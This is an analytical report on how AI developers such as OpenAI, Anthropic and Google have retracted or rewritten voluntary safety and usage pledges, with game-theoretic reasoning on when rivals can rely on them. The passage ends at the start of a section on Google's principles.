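# When AI companies withdraw or rewrite their public pledges: what the record shows about relying on them

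## What AI companies have promised and how promises get changed

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish promises about how they will develop, release and sell them. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini, through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI have all done so. Some promises concern customers, such as a rule against using a model to design weapons. Others concern the company's own work, such as a commitment to hold back a dangerous model until safeguards are ready. This report calls these promises *pledges*, meaning public statements that a company will or will not do something, made without a legal duty to make them.

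A company can usually change a pledge it made voluntarily. Several of the largest developers have done so since January 2024, with changes ranging from an amended footnote to a deleted ban. How much a change matters depends partly on what kind of document the pledge was in.

### Four kinds of pledge

A *usage policy* sets rules for what customers may do with a company's models. Anthropic reissues its policy about once a year. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October and in force from 12 November, gathered scattered rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section and added controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions by itself. These rules bind customers, while the company's own promise to enforce them and not to sell its models for forbidden purposes is only implied.

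Statements of principle are shorter and broader. The best-known case is Google's AI Principles, which its chief executive Sundar Pichai published in June 2018. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Such a list directly covers the company's own conduct, but it contains no tests or deadlines that an outsider could use to check whether the company is complying.

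A *frontier safety framework* is a document in which a company names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards it requires at each ("frontier" models are the most capable of their day). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, first proposed these frameworks. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. The 2025 version of the RSP, for example, required stronger protection against misuse and theft for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework. All twelve described safeguards on deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

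The fourth kind begins with a government, which negotiates a text and invites companies to sign it. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, as the law firm WilmerHale set out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, sort the eight commitments under three heads:

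- Product safety: attacking one's own models to find their flaws ("red-teaming"), and sharing information about risks with governments and other companies.
- Security: protecting model weights, the learned numbers that amount to the model itself, and rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities.
- Public trust: marking AI-generated content, reporting what models can and cannot do, researching risks to society, and applying AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

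The scope of these commitments changed early. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. A company well behind the leaders would have had very few obligations under the July wording and somewhat more under the September wording.

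In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments secured a second set of commitments from 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*). Four more joined later. The signatories promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable before a summit in France in early 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Seoul Summit*). Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company that cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds will, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all. The Seoul commitments are largely a promise to write a frontier safety framework and follow it. Most of the twelve companies on METR's list published their frameworks after the summit.

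The most recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. They endorsed internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The six companies already had several of these measures in place, as Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

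### Who can change a pledge

In practice, a company changes a usage policy or statement of principles by editing a web page. The old wording disappears unless someone has kept a copy. Anthropic gave five weeks' notice of its 2026 usage policy and summarised what was new. But no outside body has to approve such edits, and Google's 2018 principles did not name anyone inside the company who had to approve them either.

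The frameworks vary much more in who must approve a change. METR collected the amendment clauses of all twelve as they stood in December 2025. Two companies required approval from the board of directors. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect part of the board. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, needed board approval, with advice from outside experts, to raise its danger thresholds. G42, of Abu Dhabi, left the decision to a committee of executives. At Microsoft, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviewed updates, which the company published at once "where appropriate". OpenAI sent proposals through an internal safety advisory group and then its ordinary decision process. Google DeepMind referred them to "the appropriate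 corporate governance bodies", which it did not name. In the clauses METR quotes, the other six companies (Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Naver, Nvidia and xAI) promised or expected updates but did not specify who must approve them.

The strictest of these procedures, a board vote, is still internal to the company. Even the Trust has only a right to be consulted on changes to the RSP. Lawmakers have begun to require companies to disclose changes, but not to get outside consent for them. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

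The government-brokered pledges seem to have no procedure for changing them. Under the White House's 2023 *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, the signatories intended their commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues arrive. The text has no early exit clause and no penalties, and Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for creating no way to monitor what companies did. A company can therefore let such a pledge lapse without editing anything. The commitments survived when the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, since they had never depended on it. The Seoul commitments have a further weakness. Each signatory works to the thresholds in its own framework, so a company that rewrites its framework also changes what its Seoul pledge requires, without any change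 to the Seoul text.

### Retractions, rewrites and conditions

A *retraction* is the removal of a pledge without an equivalent replacement. A *rewrite* is a change in wording that keeps the pledge but alters what it requires. Rewrites can make a policy require less or more. In May 2025 Anthropic weakened the RSP's stronger security standard by amending a footnote that listed the thieves the standard did not have to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened the policy by giving the Trust the power to approve its choice of external reviewers. Anthropic's public page of RSP versions (2026) lists both changes with their dates.

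A *quiet change* is a retraction or rewrite that the company did not announce as a change to the pledge. It still counts as quiet if a journalist discovers the edit a week later, or if the company issues a press release about the new document that lists the additions but leaves out the deletion. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found commitments that appeared to have weakened from one version to the next without clear justification. They complain that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat when a company keeps no change log.

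A *pause commitment* is a pledge to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained one, which the research institute GovAI describes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic still summed up the whole policy as a public commitment of this type. The pledge was also a *unilateral commitment*, meaning one that holds whatever other companies do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a more recent unilateral commitment by the company to give outside evaluators access like that of employees.

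The opposite arrangement is a *competitor clause*, which lets a company lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without equivalent ones. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Anthropic now makes some of its promises conditional on its lead over rivals. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it will delay a highly capable model for safety while it has a clear lead, and only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. This promise lapses when a rival catches up, so it would seem to offer a company close behind little more than a competitor clause does. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to it.

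### Whose restraint depends on the promise

A *rival* is anyone whose restraint depends on the company's, such as a competing developer. Suppose a developer plans to hold back a profitable model for six months because another laboratory has promised to do the same, and the other laboratory deletes its promise in the fourth month. The developer has lost four months of sales and perhaps its place in the market, and the world is not noticeably safer. Anthropic defends itself with a similar argument in version 3.4, saying that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

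The other sort of rival is a foreign government, which may change how quickly its armed forces adopt AI and how tightly it regulates its own companies if it believes that American laboratories will refuse certain work. A Chinese official who reads an American company's ban on weapons use would want to know whether the company would keep the ban after a request from the Pentagon. Amodei, in turn, gives the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first as one of his reasons for rejecting a general halt.

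Employees, customers and the public also rely on pledges, but they have no AI programme of their own to hold back. A rival that holds back its programme because of a pledge needs that pledge to last at least as long as its own restraint.

### Four questions about any change

Changes to pledges differ in whether the company announced them, whether the old text permitted them, what replaced that text, and whether the company's conduct changed. Critics tend to describe them all as broken promises.

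A company can announce a change without showing every edit. Anthropic announced version 3.0 of the RSP on 24 February 2026 and gave its reasons in a dedicated post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (2026). Its page of versions offers marked-up comparisons with the previous text for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which was a comprehensive rewrite. Readers who wanted to know exactly which sentences had been removed had to compare the two documents themselves.

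The old text nearly always permits changes. All twelve frameworks that METR examined provide for updates, and Anthropic calls the RSP a living document. A company that follows its amendment procedure has broken no rule, but a rival that relied on the old wording is no better off for that. A company that departs from a text still in force does break a rule. Anthropic reported a small instance in October 2024, when it said it had finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. The next version set the limit at six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. That may well be right, but a rival would notice that Anthropic loosened the rule after breaching it.

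Whether a change counts as a retraction or a rewrite depends on what replaced the old text, and the live web page alone can mislead. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. In October 2026 it removed the goal of building an internal method of attacking its own safeguards that would match the hundreds of participants in its public bug bounty. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic's archive of the old wording, records that the company removed the goal because it had met it almost three months early. Without the archive, outsiders would have seen that the goal was gone but not why.

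A company's conduct can differ from its written commitments. Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026. Nine months later it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its behaviour became stricter, at least on release, after it had loosened the text. A company can just as easily leave its wording in place while its practice slips, which is much harder to detect. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit of their study, that documented commitments may not match what companies do. Wang and colleagues had to score companies on what they disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it received no credit. Of the four questions, whether conduct matches the text probably matters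 most to a rival, and it is the one with the least public evidence.

### The main changes, January 2024 to February 2026

| Date | Company | Document | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Usage policy | Deletes the explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses |
| 4 February 2025 | Google | AI Principles | Deletes the list of applications it would not pursue |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Issues version 2, with a competitor clause |
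| August 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework | Replaces its draft of February 2025 |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Issues version 3.0, with revised capability levels |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Issues version 3.0, without the unilateral pause commitment |

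## Theory: when a rival should believe a promise that can be withdrawn

A company can withdraw a pledge that a rival is relying on. Economists and political scientists have studied promises of this kind since the 1950s, mostly with employers, governments and nuclear powers in mind. Much of their reasoning also applies to AI companies, with some adjustments.

### Promises that cost nothing to make

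Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send, does not bind the sender and cannot be verified by the listener. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, and Rayco, an employer that does not. If Sally would enjoy a demanding job only when she is able enough to do it, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability even when it is false, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

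A pledge to pause seems closer to the case of the better-paid job, because nearly every AI company would like competitors and regulators to think it cautious, whether or not it is. A rival can therefore learn little from the pledge alone about which companies mean it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender who wants to exaggerate only somewhat will in effect report a broad category, not an exact value. Farrell and Rabin explain why, using a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. If Rayco believed exact figures, Sally would inflate hers, and if Rayco discounted them, she would inflate them further. If Rayco recognises only a few broad categories, however, claiming the next one up may get her a job she cannot handle, so she tells the truth. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the broader the categories become, until the message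 conveys nothing. By this reasoning, a rival might believe that a company is among the more cautious developers, but not that it would stop at the exact threshold in its framework.

A pledge is also a statement about what the company intends to do, and Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A message is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if the listener's belief gives the speaker an incentive to carry it out. If two friends want to eat together and one tells the other "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner", the message passes both tests.

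Published pledges are not pure cheap talk, because outsiders can sometimes compare a company's conduct with its pledge, and a company caught breaking its word may lose staff or customers. Farrell and Rabin also concede that people lie less than game theory predicts. So a rival can use the theory as a starting point and ask what the company would gain if the rival believed a false pledge.

### Why an honest company may not keep its word

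Even a sincere company may find, when the time comes, that keeping its promise no longer makes sense. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, and the standard account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of its examples is a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. But people can see that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building dams to letting the houses flood. So they build the houses anyway, and the government then builds the dams.

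The formal version has two periods. Other people make a decision x₁ in the first, and a policymaker sets a policy π₂ in the second. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the π₂ they expect, and the best plan takes this influence into account. By the second period, however, x₁ is in the past, and a policymaker who then picks the best π₂ ignores the influence. Kydland and Prescott show that the result is generally worse, by the policymaker's own standards, than sticking to the original plan.

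For an AI company, π₂ is a pause next year and x₁ is a competitor's restraint this year. The company promises to pause if its safeguards are not ready, hoping that the competitor will slow down too. A year later, pausing cannot change what the competitor did and would only lose the company sales. The company may no longer want to pause, even if its values and managers have not changed. Kydland and Prescott stress that discretion fails even when policymakers are not "stupid or evil". A foreign government convinced that a chief executive is sincere should therefore still ask what he will want to do next year.

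Kydland and Prescott's argument fits AI developers imperfectly. They mainly describe a government facing many private citizens, although they note that the same paradox arises for a dominant company in an industry. Two AI developers of similar size expect to deal with each other repeatedly, so each has a reason to protect its credibility, and the two-period example leaves this out.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that deviations are easy to see, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest that Congress could pass economic policy rules that take effect only after two years. AI companies change their pledges much faster. Even the five weeks' notice Anthropic gave of its 2026 usage policy was short by comparison.

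A notice period would help a rival even if the company could still change anything in its pledge. A rival that needs six months to restart a halted training programme could rely fairly safely on a pledge with six months' notice. An exception for emergencies would weaken that protection, because the company would probably decide for itself what counts as an emergency, and its leaders are likely to see a rival's breakthrough as one.

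### Making a promise costly to break

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) points out that companies have a legal right to be sued. Without it, nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with one. In his words, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." A company that makes a pledge with no legal penalty attached gives up most of that power and has to find a substitute.

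One substitute is careful drafting. Schelling advises anyone making a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgment, because visible loopholes make the threat less credible. The same should hold for promises. He also advises tying a bargain to something observable, even if the parties care about something else. His example of a failure is a 1950 American plan to give more Marshall Plan aid to countries with sound policies. Officials had never fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had received more or less than it otherwise would have. A promise to pause "until safeguards are adequate" has the same defect. A promise not to start a training run above a stated size before an outside evaluator reports would be cruder, but a rival could check it more easily.

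Schelling also suggests dividing a large promise into small ones. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does will both be tempted to cheat. If they take turns giving small instalments, neither ever risks more than one. Two AI developers could trade pauses of a few weeks before either relied on the other to pause for a year.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways a leader can back up words with costs. *Tying hands* creates costs that the leader will incur later if he backs down, while *sinking costs* means incurring them up front, for example by mobilising troops. Either can be a *costly signal*, an act too costly for an actor who does not intend to keep its word.

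The difference matters when a company can edit its pledge. Money spent on a safety laboratory is evidence that the company cares about safety, which helps with the cheap-talk problem. But that money has been spent whether or not the company later pauses, so it does little about time inconsistency. Tied hands help with both problems because they add a penalty for backing down that still applies when the company is tempted to do so.

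*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types by distinguishing when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender later does. In 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four types to AI. The examples in the table are CSET's.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise affect the cost? | Example in AI |
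|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it backs down | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification, and accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can offset the cost by following through | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

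CSET counts public policy statements as a way of tying hands. That seems too generous for a pledge on a web page the company controls, because such a pledge ties the company's hands only to the extent that somebody notices a change and penalizes the company for it.

Experiments give the theory some support. Quek found that all four mechanisms raised credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament that both of Fearon's signals affected their judgments of a leader's resolve. These experiments tested what observers believe, but not whether they were right to believe it.

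Scholars also disagree about how often anyone ties their hands at all. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that Schelling's picture of the Cold War is wrong and that states keep their commitments flexible to avoid being dragged into the wrong war. If Reiter is right about states, it would be odd to expect companies to bind themselves more tightly. A rival should then not treat an escape clause as proof of bad faith, since sincere actors want escape clauses too. But it still cannot rely on the pledge in the circumstances the clause covers.

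### The pause commitment as a game

How much a promise to pause can achieve depends on what each developer wants. Suppose a company and a competitor each choose whether to pause or race. The payoffs below come from two standard games that Farrell and Rabin present as stories, one about effort at work and one about hunting. Each cell lists the company's payoff first.

**Version 1: racing pays whatever the other does (the prisoner's dilemma)**

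| | Competitor pauses | Competitor races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Company races** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

**Version 2: each prefers restraint if the other restrains (the stag hunt)**

| | Competitor pauses | Competitor races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Company races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing earns each side one more point than pausing, whatever the other does. A promise to pause fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, and a competitor would race even if it believed the promise.

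In the stag hunt, the promise is self-committing, because a company that expects the competitor to pause does better by pausing too (9 against 8). It is not self-signaling, because a company that secretly plans to race also wants the competitor to pause, since it then gets 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise is worthless. Farrell and Rabin find his argument strong but suspect that talking would still help. The competitor would need to be very confident that the company will pause, however. If it puts the chance at *p*, pausing is better only if 9*p* is more than 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which means *p* must exceed 0.875.

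A competitor clause frees the company from its pledge if the competitor races. In the prisoner's dilemma the competitor always races, so the clause always applies and the pledge restrains nobody. Without the clause, a company that kept its word would pause alone. That is the worst result for the company, but one of the two developers would still be restrained.

The clause also offers to pause if the competitor does. If a court enforced that offer, a competitor choosing first would pause, because it would get 7 by pausing and 6 by racing. Schelling discusses a game of this form and concludes that at least one side must be able to bind itself to restraint. A company that can edit its pledge cannot bind itself. Once the competitor has paused, the company gains by racing, so the permission to race is the only part of the clause it has any reason to act on.

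In the stag hunt the same clause is reasonable, because it describes what the company would want to do anyway and protects it from the payoff of 0. A competitor that intends to pause loses nothing, because it will never trigger the clause. The clause may also make the pledge easier to believe, since a competitor would doubt a promise to accept 0. The main danger is that the company wrongly decides the competitor is racing and drops its own safeguards. The competitor will then respond, and both will end up racing. The company should therefore have to show evidence before it uses the clause.

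Recent models differ on which game AI developers face, largely because they are based on different assumptions about risk. Anthropic's argument that a lone pause lets the least careful developers set the pace does not settle the question, since pausing alone is the worst outcome in both games.

- *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development pays more in every round whatever the other company does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But each unsafe choice adds to a risk that can later strike whichever company is ahead, so restraint may still pay over the whole race.
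- In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. With Gan's illustrative numbers they rush through the most dangerous period in 18 months, whereas a common rule would stretch it to 69. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way. This is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, although a lone pledge does achieve something.
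- Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the risk of disaster is low, the only equilibrium (a pattern that neither company would gain by leaving on its own) is racing. If it is high, only restraint survives. In between, both are possible, as in the stag hunt.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is worthwhile if the annual risk of disaster during a race is at least as large as the annual profit growth the companies would give up by slowing down. More precisely, two companies that start level with each other and with safety do at least as well by keeping to the pace of safety research as by racing if the effective hazard, which is roughly this risk, is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed,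 and α − β is the rate at which their profits grow when both race. Nobody knows the risk of disaster, and two companies that disagree about it may think they are playing different games. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal models, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

Repetition can also turn the first game into something like the second. Farrell and Rabin describe two companies that agree to restrict output until one of them cheats. If both care enough about future profits, neither gains by cheating. A competitor clause could have the same effect between AI developers if each could detect cheating quickly and one period of cheating did not decide the race.

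### How far a withdrawal should change a rival's mind

Where belief can matter, as in the stag hunt, a rival has to estimate how likely the company is to keep its next promise, and the company's record is evidence for that estimate. The numbers in the following example are made up for illustration.

Suppose a firm company keeps its promise under pressure with probability 0.9, and a flexible one with probability 0.3. A rival cannot tell them apart and puts the probability that a company is firm at 0.6. Imagine 100 such companies under pressure. Of the 60 firm ones, 54 keep their promise and 6 withdraw it. Of the 40 flexible ones, 12 keep it and 28 withdraw it. So 6 of the 34 companies that withdraw their promise are firm, or about 0.18, compared with 54 of the 66 that keep it, or about 0.82.

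Given these beliefs, the chance that the company keeps its next promise after a withdrawal is 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.3, or about 0.41.

| What the rival has seen | Belief that the company is firm | Chance that it keeps the next promise under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| A promise withdrawn under pressure | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| A promise kept under pressure | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| A promise kept without pressure | 0.60 | 0.66 |

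The last row assumes that without pressure a firm company keeps its word with probability 0.99 and a flexible one with probability 0.97. Seeing the company keep its word then raises the belief that it is firm only from 0.600 to 0.605, because almost any company would have kept it. A pledge not to sell to a customer who has never asked to buy faces no such pressure, however many years it has stood.

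Whether 0.66 or 0.79 is high enough depends on what the rival stands to lose. If the loss from wrongly relying on the promise is three times the gain from rightly relying on it, relying is worthwhile only when *p* is more than 3(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 0.75. The rival should therefore rely on the company only after seeing it keep one promise under pressure. After a withdrawal, the company would have to keep three promises in a row under pressure before the rival should rely on it. Without pressure, even a company with no withdrawals would have to keep 34 promises to pass the 0.75 threshold.

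The numbers in this example depend on why companies withdraw. Suppose good reasons for changing course are so common that even a firm company has only a 0.6 chance of keeping its word. A withdrawal is then weaker evidence of bad character, and belief that the company is firm falls only to about 0.46. But the company's promises are no safer to rely on, because the chance that the next one holds is still just 0.44, and even a perfect record could not raise it above 0.6.

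The example also assumes that companies do not change. A new chief executive or a new government could make a record of kept promises much less informative.

### When an open withdrawal helps

A company can reply that openly withdrawing the pledges it no longer means makes the rest more believable. Suppose a rival thinks the company means six of its ten pledges but does not know which. If the company withdraws three of the four it does not mean, six of the remaining seven are sincere, and the sincere share rises from 60% to about 86%.

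I think this reply is sound under fairly narrow conditions.

To give a rival more reason to trust its remaining pledges, the company must remove the ones it no longer means. If it instead removes whichever pledge has just become hard to keep, the remaining ones are only those that haven't been tested yet, and the rival learns nothing good about them. The company also has to withdraw pledges before it comes under pressure. A company that reviews its pledges in a quiet year may well be a firm one updating its commitments, whereas the company in the worked example withdraws in the middle of a dispute.

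Breaking a standing pledge must also hurt the company more than withdrawing it would. Otherwise a flexible company would leave every pledge published, take credit for them all and ignore them when it suited it. The rival must also be able to see every withdrawal, because a single unannounced change gives it reason to doubt that the remaining list is complete.

This reply fits Schelling's account of undoing a commitment, which he says means disconnecting it from one's reputation, not simply neglecting it. A company may manage this by giving notice and explaining what has changed, but a competitor that relied on the old pledge still bears the resulting losses.

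## Case histories: the bans on military and weapons use

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each loosened a rule against military or weapons use of their AI. All three now work with the American armed forces or their suppliers. Most of the old and new wording survives, so there is little dispute about what changed, but people still disagree about why the companies made the changes and what the later contracts allow.

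### OpenAI drops "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On that day OpenAI published a rewritten policy that no longer mentioned military use. The new policy still barred customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons. The Intercept revealed the deletion two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*.

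The log at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still has an entry for the revision made on that date. The entry describes the new version as "clearer" and more specific about particular services, but it doesn't mention the military ban, so a reader could not have learned of that change from it. The log also lists ten earlier revisions since February 2021, so a careful reader would have known that the policy could change.

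OpenAI spokesman Niko Felix gave The Intercept two explanations for the policy change. He first said OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. OODA Loop noted that OpenAI opened its store for these custom chatbots on the same day it changed the policy, which supports this explanation. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a fuller statement to Verdict, the company said it was already working with DARPA and that its old policy had left unclear whether such work counted as "military".

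Judging by the DARPA explanation, OpenAI seems to have started working with a military agency without being sure that its own rule allowed it, and then removed the rule. An exception for defensive cybersecurity would also have resolved that uncertainty. The claim that the new policy is clearer is less convincing, at least on military use, because Felix would not say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use, whereas the old wording had left little doubt.

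But the old ban was weaker in practice than its wording implied. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it intended to enforce it. Custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform suggested that American military staff were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. Microsoft, a major defence contractor, also resold OpenAI's tools.

Two of the experts The Intercept consulted in January 2024 predicted where the new wording would lead, and OpenAI's later documents largely support them. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the wording left room to support military operations as long as the product was not itself a weapon. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, said the emphasis had moved from safety to flexibility and compliance with the law.

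| Date | Document | Position on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Until 10 January 2024 | Usage policy | Bans "weapons development" and "military and warfare" |
| From 10 January 2024 | Usage policy | Bans using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| February 2026 | Contract with the Pentagon | Allows "all lawful purposes", with some limits |
| July 2026 | Principles for national security partnerships | Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed" |
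| From 20 November 2026 | Usage policy | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use"; national security uses need OpenAI's approval |

### What OpenAI has done for the Pentagon since

OpenAI's conduct had clearly changed by July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with planned uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". A ban on "military and warfare" would have ruled out nearly all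 of this work.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, shortly after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic over limits on such use broke down. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, lists three "red lines": no use of OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

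The contract language OpenAI published is looser than these red lines. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon sets Department policy, so it appears to have written part of the limit itself. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes to them would not loosen it. On 2 March the company added a clause against deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans. It also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

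OpenAI relies more heavily on technical controls. It runs the models on its own cloud service rather than on devices such as drones, keeps control of the filters that block forbidden requests, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government. If these controls work, they are better than the old ban, which depended on customers following a published policy, but they are much harder for an outsider to check. While the ban stood, a Pentagon contract would have been enough to show that OpenAI had departed from it. Now a rival would have to know how soldiers use a classified system to tell whether OpenAI is keeping to its limits.

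In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described a clause in a contract document that called for special models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the clause came from a Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the language. The Pentagon also denied that any active contract contained the phrase. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. On 6 February, OpenAI had signed a paper agreeing to a contract version with the same number as the disputed document. The later version, which covers classified networks, has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text.

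OpenAI and the Pentagon may well be right that this was a draft, and The Intercept has a conflict of interest because it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. But outsiders can't confirm whether it was a draft until the government releases the final text, and the government hasn't said when it will.

OpenAI has announced its recent changes much more openly. In July 2026 it published principles along with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). There it describes "an evolution in our approach", which it attributes to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the threats that countries face. The principles do not rule out offensive military operations. They apply extra scrutiny to systems that help choose targets, and they allow a system to act without a person approving every action as long as people decide in advance what kind of target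 it may engage, for how long and where.

These principles are hard to reconcile with what Felix told The Intercept in January 2024, which was that OpenAI prohibited any use of its technology, "including by the military", to use weapons or injure others. The November 2026 usage policy still bans weapons use, but it lets OpenAI exempt selected partners from some of its rules, giving national security work as an example. Anyone reassured in January 2024 by the part of the ban that remained could rely on it for about two and a half years at most.

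### Google's list and its removal

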